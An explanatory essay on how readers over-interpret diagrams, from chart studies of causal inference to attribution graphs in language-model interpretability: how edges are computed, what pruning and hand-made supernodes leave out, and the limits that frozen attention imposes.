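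Participants wrote down what they concluded and why. They then rated how much they agreed with a causal statement, for example that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often.

| Format | Trials in which people volunteered a causal conclusion | Average agreement with the causal statement (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 39.0% | 71.3 |
| Bar graph | 33.8% | 76.6 |
| Scatter plot | 20.6% | 67.3 |
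| Line graph | 18.4% | 68.4 |

The statement about breakfast is a general claim of counterfactual dependence. A correlation alone can't support it, since organized students might both eat breakfast and study more. Many participants accepted such statements anyway, which is over-reading if they relied on the chart.

The mistake looks much more common in one column than in the other. In most trials people did not volunteer a causal conclusion, but average agreement was high when the researchers offered them one. A study that measured only agreement would make causal over-reading look nearly universal. Headlines may have a similar effect, because they give readers a causal claim to agree with before they have drawn their own conclusion.

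Position also affected these readers. All the participants who drew a causal conclusion took the variable on the horizontal axis to be the cause and the one on the vertical axis to be the effect.

In another experiment, the same researchers removed the topics and varied how coarsely the data were grouped. Agreement with a causal statement averaged 84.8 when a chart divided the data into two groups and 63.7 when it used sixteen. Agreement that the variables were correlated also fell, from 92.3 to 69.8, so people may just have thought the relationship looked weaker in the more detailed charts, rather than being more careless about causes when the charts were simpler.

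### What readers already believe

In the experiment with topics, the plausibility of the causal claim affected agreement much more than the choice of chart did. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) examined this more closely in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*. A causal prior is what someone already believes about whether one thing causes another. The researchers measured these priors by asking 92 people to rate 56 pairs of concepts from 1 (no causal relationship) to 5 (a strong one) without showing them any data. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 people chose 1. For alcohol consumption and the severity of liver disorders, 85 chose 4 or 5.

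Another 229 people rated the same pairs while looking at a bar chart, line chart or scatter plot that showed an invented association of varying strength. A stronger association led to higher causal ratings, but so did a stronger prior belief. Even when a line chart showed no association, each extra point of prior belief went with a causal rating about half a point higher. The data also made less difference when the prior belief was stronger. Going from no association to a complete one raised the rating by 1.26 points for pairs with a fairly weak prior belief and by 1.01 points for pairs with a fairly strong one.

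Some of this is not over-reading. The researchers asked participants how much an increase in one thing would cause an increase in the other, and people who know that heavy drinking damages the liver should say so whatever the chart looks like. They would be mistaken only if they thought the chart had shown it.

Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, followed this up with open-ended questions. They chose scatter plots in which pilot viewers were equally likely to notice a trend or clusters. When the charts showed two variables that people strongly expect to be causally linked, 60 online participants described a trend in 89% of their main observations and used explicitly causal language in 34%. They tended to use less causal language when that expectation was weak.

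The researchers also asked ten people to mark up printed charts with colored pens so that others could understand what they had seen. The annotations for strong priors included arrows and firm conclusions, while those for weak priors included question marks. As in Heiser and Tversky's drawing task, people who had a causal process in mind used arrows to show it.

None of these chart studies tested network diagrams, so the results may not carry over. A scatter plot summarizes many cases, so it can show a correlation that readers mistake for a cause. A line between two company directors records a single fact about two people. A reader who concludes from it that one director influenced the other is also over-reading, but isn't mistaking a correlation for a cause. The effect of prior beliefs seems more likely to carry over than the effects of any particular chart format. Someone who already thinks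 a senator is corrupt would probably read a line between the senator and a hospital executive as a bribe with little prompting from the diagram, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### The experiment nobody has run

Research on how people see charts has largely neglected networks, which Bae, Cave and colleagues call "understudied in graphical perception". The existing studies mostly measure how quickly and accurately people complete tasks such as finding the shortest path between two nodes. A newspaper reader could find that path quickly and correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

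No published experiment appears to have tested what members of the public conclude about causes from a network diagram in the news, though researchers have studied other news graphics. Tong (2024), in *Diagrammatic thinking and audience reading of COVID-19 data visualisations*, looked at how people in the UK read charts of the pandemic, and notes that too little is known about how audiences interpret even these. The belief that network diagrams mislead news readers about causes is plausible, but it rests on studies of other graphics and on expert opinion.

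A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show participants the same drawing of three people joined by arrows, telling one group that an arrow means a payment and another that it means a seat on the same board. Half of each group would also get a news article. Participants would write down what they thought had happened before saying which of the six claims they accepted. If both groups told the same story of influence from the drawing alone, the arrows would be the cause of the misreading. If only people who had read the article told that story, the text would be the main cause.

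## What does an edge in an attribution graph mean?

An edge in an attribution graph shows how much one node adds to a later one in a stand-in for the language model. To build the stand-in, Ameisen and colleagues train features to imitate part of the model, swap them in for that part, and correct the result so that it matches the model on one prompt. An edge is therefore harder to explain than an arrow that stands for a payment in a news diagram, which a caption can explain in a few words.

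### Training the features

At each token position, a language model has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer's attention and MLP take their input from this list and add their output to it.

The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each feature multiplies every number in the residual stream at one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total is the feature's input. If the input is above the feature's threshold, the feature is active and its activation equals the input. Otherwise its activation is zero. An active feature then adds a pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the imitated MLP output at its own layer and every later one. The pattern is fixed for each layer but can differ between layers.

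Training pushes the transcoder to match the output of every MLP while keeping few features active. These aims conflict, so the match is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a normalized error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable model, they used up to 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token, and the error was 21.7%.

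### Building the stand-in

The simplest stand-in is the original model with features in place of all its MLPs. But an error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the stand-in and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats how closely the features reproduce the MLPs' output as a separate standard from how closely the whole model behaves like the original after the swap.

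A replacement model that often gives a different answer from the original is a poor guide to why the original answered as it did. So Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, which they call the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's output and the features' approximation of it. They add these differences back as constants, which the graph shows as error nodes.

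They also hold constant the attention pattern, which determines how much each token position takes from each earlier one, and the divisors that the model uses to rescale the residual stream. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph includes what attention carried between positions, but not why the model attended to those positions.

On that prompt, the local replacement model's output exactly matches the original's. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features capture how the model works. Even if the features were useless, the error nodes would make up the whole difference and the outputs would still match. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it further away. Researchers have to change something in both models to find out whether they respond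 in the same way.

Holding attention and the divisors constant makes every step between one feature and the next linear. Doubling a feature's activation doubles what it adds to a later feature's input, and the contributions of different features add up. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds.

### Calculating an edge

The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is:

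A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. w(s→t) includes every route from source to target that does not pass through another feature. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one token position, and others go through attention to a later position.

For example, suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers. For each unit of activation, a feature at layer 3 writes (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0, 2) at layer 4. A feature at layer 6 reads by adding the two numbers. Each unit of the first feature's activation therefore adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the second feature's input, so w is 3. If the first feature has an activation of 2 on this prompt, the edge weight is 6. If the features were at different token positions, attention would also scale and transform what the first feature writes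 before the second feature reads it.

According to *circuit-tracer*, a program can find all the edges into a target node with a single backward pass, a calculation that starts at the target and works back through the model. Repeating this for each target produces the whole graph.

A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant in some transcoders. (The text of *Circuit Tracing* describes adding up the edges themselves, but its equation adds up only the w terms, apparently by mistake.) Some edges are negative. When the 18-layer model completed a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features had positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace a path back past them.

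### Why the largest edge may not have the largest effect

Researchers often test these methods on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Neuronpedia reports that in a graph for the small open model Gemma-2 (2B), features for "Texas" became active first, followed by features for saying "Austin". In a simple example with invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature might have a threshold of 5 and receive input from two other features and an error node.

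| Source | Activation × weight | Edge | Share of input | Input if removed | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2 × 3 | 6 | 60% | 4 (inactive) | −100% |
| "capital" | 1.5 × 2 | 3 | 30% | 7 | −30% |
| Error node | – | 1 | 10% | 9 | −10% |

The total input to the "say Austin" feature is 10, which is above its threshold, so the feature is active. "Texas" supplies 60% of that input, but removing it leaves 4, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off completely. Removing "capital", which supplies 30%, leaves 7, so the activation falls by the same 30%.

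The effect of removing a source depends on the threshold as well as the edge. If the threshold were 3, "say Austin" would stay active without "Texas", with an activation of 4. If it were 8, removing either "Texas" or "capital" would switch the feature off, so both removals would have the same effect even though one edge is twice as large as the other. The edges would be 6 and 3 in both cases.

### Influence through several steps

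"Texas" may also affect the final answer by other routes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a node's indirect influence to measure how much it affects another node through all the paths between them.

They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their total so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix, N, gives each source's share of each target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path. N² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all together gives the influence matrix:

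B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)^(−1) − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model.

Suppose the output "Austin" gets half its input from "say Austin" and the other half directly from "Texas". The direct path gives "Texas" an influence of 0.5, and the path through "say Austin" adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. "Capital" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the error node has 0.05. These three add up to 1. "Say Austin" has an influence of 0.5, but this overlaps with the other three because "say Austin" only passes on what it received from them.

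Influence approximates a counterfactual effect better than a single edge does, but it can still be wrong. Removing "capital" would lower the activation of "say Austin" by 30% and the output's input by 15%, which matches its influence of 0.15. Removing "Texas" would cut the direct path and also switch off "say Austin", so the output would lose all its input, not the 80% expected from its influence. The calculation assumes that a feature's contribution shrinks in proportion to its input, which is false when the feature crosses its threshold.

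Taking absolute values can cause a larger error, in which a node is assigned half of the influence on an output even though removing it would not change that output. Suppose an output receives 8 from one feature, 4 from a second and −4 from a third, and the third gets all its input from the second. Removing the second feature also switches off the third, so the output's total input stays at 8. But with absolute values, the second feature's influence is 0.25 directly and another 0.25 through the third, or 0.5 in total.

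Researchers use influence mainly to decide which nodes and edges to keep when they cut a graph down to a readable size. If a graph has several possible outputs, they weight each output by its probability.

### Which claims an edge supports

As the A→B→C example showed, an edge in the stand-in shows that two nodes are related, in which direction, and how much one contributes to the other. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes edge weights as measuring each node's "direct causal contribution" to the nodes that follow it. That is accurate for the stand-in, where the contributions are exact.

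An edge is only a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers who make these graphs generally describe it that way. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) treats circuit tracing as a tool for generating hypotheses. The researchers made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and used a language model to pick out ten for people to review. In one, Gemma-2 (2B) continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many of the influential features were about rivers, although the prompt did not mention water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the river features reflect planning.

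The graph shows that river features influenced the word "Fork" in the stand-in. To claim that the original model was planning the name of a river, researchers would need to show that changing those features changes what the model writes next. The features might instead be active because highways in Wikipedia articles often follow rivers.

Even for the stand-in, an edge alone isn't enough evidence for the three strongest claims. Establishing a general rule, for example, requires looking at other prompts. Neuronpedia calls attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning that they can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

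A program calculates each edge from a single prompt, so an edge is not a correlation. Two features that are often active together may have no edge between them, because the output of one does not affect the input of the other.

The difference can matter in practice. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators. In one test, researchers tried to override the color a model associates with an object. In SD3.5-medium, changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing features that were active at the same time. It also destroyed the object less often, though it still did so about a third of the time.

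Correlations could still affect an edge through the transcoder's training. If two things almost always occur together in the training text, the transcoder might learn to reproduce an MLP's output from one of them when the MLP itself uses the other. The edge would then be an exact contribution in the stand-in, but it would represent a mechanism that the original model does not use. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder that matched the MLPs perfectly on its training data might have learned a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar text.

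### Weights across many prompts

Researchers can look for general rules by studying the transcoder's weights without choosing a prompt. The part of w that runs directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight. In the two-number example, the virtual weight is 3 whether or not either feature is active.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) similarly distinguishes its map, which includes every channel that the weights permit, from an attribution graph, which includes only the channels that one prompt uses. The map covers a model's own components instead of learned features.

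Many of the permitted channels may never matter. Because millions of features share the residual stream, some have large virtual weights between them even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They checked the connections of 1,000 features against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in that text. They note that they may have missed rare cases.

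One remedy is to adjust the virtual weights using co-activation statistics, which measure how strongly features are active together. The version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

V is the virtual weight, and E means the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, their TWERA is zero. If another pair has a virtual weight of 0.5 and the source has an activation of 4 whenever the target is active, their TWERA is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so this pair now ranks above the first.

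When the team ranked the connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, TWERA removed many unrelated concepts that had large virtual weights. But it also gave high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, which suggests that it relies heavily on the co-activation statistics. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their TWERA is zero.

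A diagram of TWERA values partly reflects correlation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the values also depend on the dataset. Two features might have a strong connection in a dataset of news articles and a weak one in a dataset of computer code, even though the transcoder's weights are the same.

Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues had Haiku add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 (10,000 prompts) and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This is much better evidence for a general rule than one graph of 36 + 59, but the rule still describes how the transcoder adds.

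### Different features, different edges

Which contributions count as direct depends on the type of features used. Many researchers use per-layer transcoders, which are easier to train and whose features each write to only one layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared these with cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features at layer 1, with edges directly to later parts of the graph.

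The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may leave out real steps. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how that model works, even though its edges are exact for the stand-in model.

Some researchers do without transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build graphs from individual neurons in the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, questioning the common belief that neurons are too tangled to be useful. In a test of subject-verb agreement, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when the researchers set all but about 200 MLP neurons to their average values. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", which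 suggests that the two approaches are less different than they seem.

Neurons are part of the original model, so these graphs need no error nodes. To make the calculation linear, the researchers still have to hold attention patterns and divisors constant, as Ameisen and colleagues do. They must also handle the nonlinear steps inside each MLP, which a transcoder avoids by replacing the whole MLP.

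One of these steps multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the neuron's activation is 12. Setting either number to zero would remove all 12, so giving each full credit would add up to 24. Arora and colleagues use the half rule, which gives each number 6. The contributions then add up to the right total, but neither equals the effect of setting that number to zero. What an edge means in these graphs therefore depends partly on a decision about how to divide credit.

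The researchers also scale edges differently. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, an edge measures how much a source adds to the next feature's input. Arora and colleagues multiply the source's share of the next neuron's activation by that neuron's contribution to the output. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the activation of "say Austin", and "say Austin" contributes 8 to the output, the edge is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. An edge to a neuron that hardly affects the output is therefore small, even if the source supplies most of that neuron's activation.

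Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores in their graph for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups Anthropic had found in a different model using transcoder features. This is some evidence that the groups are not just a product of one method, although people chose the neurons and knew about the earlier result. When the researchers changed the activity of each group in Llama itself, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state", despite that group's high scores.

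Other versions change different parts of the method. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same neuron-based graphs but groups and labels the neurons automatically. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the formula for cross-layer edges but traces contributions to a concept the researchers choose, rather than to an output token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders on models that process images as well as text. Neuronpedia (2026) also offers a tool from the OpenMOSS team that adds attention to the graphs.

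### Other graphs with the same name

Some papers use "attribution graph" for a different kind of graph. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), the nodes are tokens or sentences from the prompt and from the model's output. If a model writes three sentences of reasoning before its answer, an edge might run from the second sentence to the answer.

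Researchers can calculate these edges with any existing method that scores how much earlier text affects later text, such as replacing part of the text and measuring how the model's output changes. Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the edges into each node add up to 1. An edge of 0.6 therefore means that the earlier piece of text accounts for 60% of the positive influence on the later one, as measured by the chosen method. Walker and Ewetz then add up influence along paths with a formula equivalent to the one for B, so the mathematics can look the same even though the nodes and the edge rule are different. They say that their graph is not "a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation".

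*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses the term in yet another way. Its graphs describe the inside of a model, but each node stands for everything the model represents at one token position and layer, not a single feature. An edge can show that the word "Dallas" contributed to a later position, but not whether it contributed information about Texas, cities or grammar.

Readers can usually tell the kind of graph from its node labels. A label such as "say Austin" indicates that the nodes are features or neurons, while a sentence from the model's answer indicates a graph of the text.

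## What is left out between the full graph and the published diagram?

The acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", is eight tokens long. With about 90 active features on each token, its attribution graph would have roughly 700 feature nodes, plus nodes for the tokens, errors and possible outputs. Ameisen and colleagues say that even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Their published drawing of how the model arrived at "DAG" has only a few labelled boxes. A program first prunes the graph, and researchers then select, merge and label what is left.

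### Pruning

The program first ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, counting all paths. It keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence and deletes the rest. Next it scores each remaining edge by multiplying the edge's share of the input to the node it points to by that node's influence, and keeps the strongest edges that make up 98% of the total. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

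Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different cutoffs on a similar acronym prompt.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. In a pruned graph, deleted nodes also count as errors. At the default setting, about 30% of the weighted input comes from sources the graph doesn't identify.

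A second measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that a researcher can trace from the output back to the prompt without passing through an error node. It is usually lower than completeness. Suppose a token feeds one feature, which feeds a second, which feeds the output, and at each of the three steps 20% of the input comes from errors. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

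That is one reason the type of transcoder matters. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, so errors can enter at more points.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean the features are good. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts. The one that reproduced the MLPs' output least accurately had the second-highest replacement score, because its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top scorer, provided more routes that avoid error nodes. Both scores also describe only the stand-in model.

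Pruning can make an output seem to have fewer causes than it does. If 100 features each supply 0.2% of the influence, they supply 20% together, but the default settings could delete all of them. A reader would see a few strong features and might take them for the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs readable. *circuit-tracer* lets users set their own thresholds, so two people can get different graphs of the same computation.

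### Boxes made by hand

Researchers turn a pruned graph into a drawing by picking out the nodes that seem important and merging those with similar roles into supernodes. In *circuit-tracer*, users group nodes by holding down the G key and clicking on them, according to the tool's download page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

Merging features into one box sometimes loses very little. For this prompt, all that matters about "Digital" is that it starts with D, and all three features in its box have positive edges to the same later nodes. The box for saying D in the right position contains six features and the one for saying A contains one, but the labels don't show this difference.

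Other boxes contain a more varied mix of features. In the diagram of the 18-layer model completing the sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" box includes features for other celebrities and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. The researchers kept such features because the features had something relevant in common on this prompt. A reader who sees only the box would reasonably assume that the model has a component specific to Jordan, and might expect it to be inactive in a sentence about synergy.

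Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts that activate them, their effects on the output or their edges, whichever matters for the claim they are making. This is a sensible way to illustrate a mechanism, but if researchers choose the groups to fit a claim, a tidy drawing is not much evidence for it. Ameisen and colleagues do follow some constraints, since they generally want the features in a box to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* also relies on human experts to get from the graph to the final circuit.

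The arrows between boxes are summaries too. An arrow's strength is a weighted average over the features in the target box, with more weight on features that get more of their input from outside the box. Suppose a box contains two equally weighted features, and "Digital" supplies 60% of the input to one and nothing to the other. The diagram would show a single arrow with a strength of 30%, although neither feature gets 30% of its input from "Digital".

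Graphs of long conversations need more merging because every extra token adds nodes. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's internal state over a whole turn of a conversation before looking for features. One turn wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, whereas the ordinary features represented digits and numerical reasoning but not the mistake. A graph of whole turns, however, can't show which word in a turn affected the output.

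### A drawing without a score

Ameisen and colleagues measured the completeness of their pruned graphs but chose not to measure how much of the model's behavior the final drawings explain, because the drawings often leave out "boring" parts that the model needs. For example, the drawings for addition problems leave out features for "this is a math problem". Omitting these features would lower any score.

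It is fair to leave such features out. A newspaper chart of the Calderon case could omit the bank that handled the payments, even though the payments required one. But the reason for leaving these features out is a weaker reason for not measuring what is left out. Without some account of what is missing, a reader can't tell whether a drawing omits only boring features or also a second important mechanism. As a possible solution, the researchers suggest comparing related prompts and setting aside the features that appear in all of them. A score could then cover only the features specific to the prompt.

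They also did not measure whether their supernodes are coherent, and leave readers to judge this themselves. Readers can do so in the interactive version, where hovering over a box shows its features, but not in a screenshot.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features automatically by how they respond to a set of test prompts. A post about the work, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports that the simplified versions of two graphs about capital cities averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. The replacement score means that a little over half of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the grouped features. The method typically keeps 200 to 700 features before grouping them, so a hand-made drawing with far fewer features might score much lower.

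### Paths that end at an error

The full graph also leaves things out. Anyone tracing a path backwards has to stop on reaching an error node. The acronym drawing omits these nodes and shows only tokens, groups of features and the output.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refuses. Features related to refusal are active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder failed to reproduce of the model's computation. The graph therefore can't show what set off the refusal. If someone drew only the labelled features, the refusal would seem to begin at the reply, and a reader might conclude that the model refused without recognizing anything in the request.

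The transcoder was likely to do badly here, since the prompt is unlike most of its training text. But the problem also occurs with less unusual prompts. In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that "in many cases" error nodes are so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits. Larger transcoders leave fewer errors, but with diminishing returns.

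### Features that stayed off

By default, a graph includes only active features. This keeps it manageable, since the transcoder has millions of others, but it can leave out features that matter because something switched them off.

Ameisen and colleagues found a case of this when they studied why Haiku sometimes invents facts. Features for familiar people and things suppress the model's "can't answer" features. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2 and gets an input of 6 from the form of the question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a familiar name contribute −5. The input falls to 1, so the feature is inactive and disappears from the graph, along with the edge representing the suppression.

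The remaining edges would show Jordan features leading to "basketball". In this example, recognizing the name also stopped the model from declining to answer, but a reader could easily conclude that it only supplied the sport. A chart of who voted for a bill would similarly leave out a lobbyist who had persuaded one opponent to stay at home.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. To find the "can't answer" features, for example, researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, and looked at features active for either. This works when there is an obvious comparison, but nobody has a general way of finding the few inactive features that matter among millions that don't. Lindsey and colleagues list this problem as an open question, noting that the graphs explain why a model did one thing but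 not why it didn't do another.

### Aunt Sally and the Second World War

The largest gap is that the graph can't show why the model attended to one position rather than another, because the stand-in model holds attention patterns constant.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to "say Sally" features and to the output. This is accurate but explains little beyond the fact that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was already in the text.

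Earlier research on small models had found a more informative answer. Some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. In this prompt, the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" came after it last time. A model that copied the most recent name could produce much the same graph, but would behave differently if the text had mentioned Uncle Bob between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

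The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens of option B but doesn't show how the model selected that option. A reader might think the model had just copied a letter, or had a bias towards B. The researchers looked beyond the graph and found three features that respond to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role.

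Ameisen and colleagues say that frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. They mostly chose to publish examples in which attention was not the interesting part. That is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but readers who know only the published examples will probably overestimate how often a graph contains the main explanation.

### Adding attention back

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, went back to both examples in July 2025. Before a head moves any information, it gives each earlier position a score. The score depends on the current position, called the query, and the earlier one, called the key. If each position is a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

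score = Σ a_i × b_j × m_ij + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i is the activation of a feature at the query, b_j is the activation of a feature at the key, and m_ij is how well the two features match according to the head's weights. For example, if the activations are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers call these contributions QK attributions, for query and key.

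The researchers also calculate how much of each edge passed through each head. This is impractical when an edge spans many layers, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Ten heads in each of five layers give 100,000 routes that use one head per layer. So they use a different kind of feature, learned from the residual stream at every layer, and draw edges only between neighboring layers. But the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so the edges may describe the model only very close to the prompt being studied.

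For Aunt Sally, the attention scores came from a general preference for names and a more specific one for the names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from what some heads used to score "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this is because later heads compensate when one stops attending to "Sally".

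In the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched a "correct answer" feature on option B with a feature indicating that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on B and adding it to A or C, and they report that the results supported the mechanism. They then tried to find out how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for the year and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid how information from the question had reached the answer. Repairing the attention gap let the researchers trace the choice back one step further, but they could not trace it past the error nodes there.

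Another example shows how an edge can mislead when the graph leaves out its attention heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" feed the features that assess the statement, and the differences between the graphs don't explain the different answers. But different heads carry the edges, with one set attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Changing the color features that these heads use was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The original kind of graph hides this distinction because it adds the heads together.

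QK attributions explain a head's scores, but they don't fully explain where it attends, because positions compete for attention. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and its only rival has a score of 0, "Sally" gets about 95% of the attention. If the rival also has a score of 3, each gets half. The explanation of Sally's score is the same in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can also inspect the rivals' scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

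### Later repairs

Some researchers have tried replacing attention with learned parts, much as a transcoder replaces the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks attention layers into many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows these units as triangles in graphs of the open model Qwen3-1.7B, alongside circles for transcoder features. Clicking on a triangle lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the unit's attention from one position to another. At least for this small model, a reader can therefore look up an answer to the question that the Aunt Sally graph left open.

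*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes another option, which is to train the model further so that its attention heads ignore most positions. Accounting for 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. The graphs are much simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

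Explaining attention on one prompt also doesn't establish what a head does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked again at the head that selected the answer in the multiple-choice example and found that none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to help the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what is about to recur, but the researchers are not sure that this is all it does.

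Another head in the same study connects the two parts of a year, since Haiku's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The QK attributions for individual examples suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The individual explanations had shown no sign of this limit.

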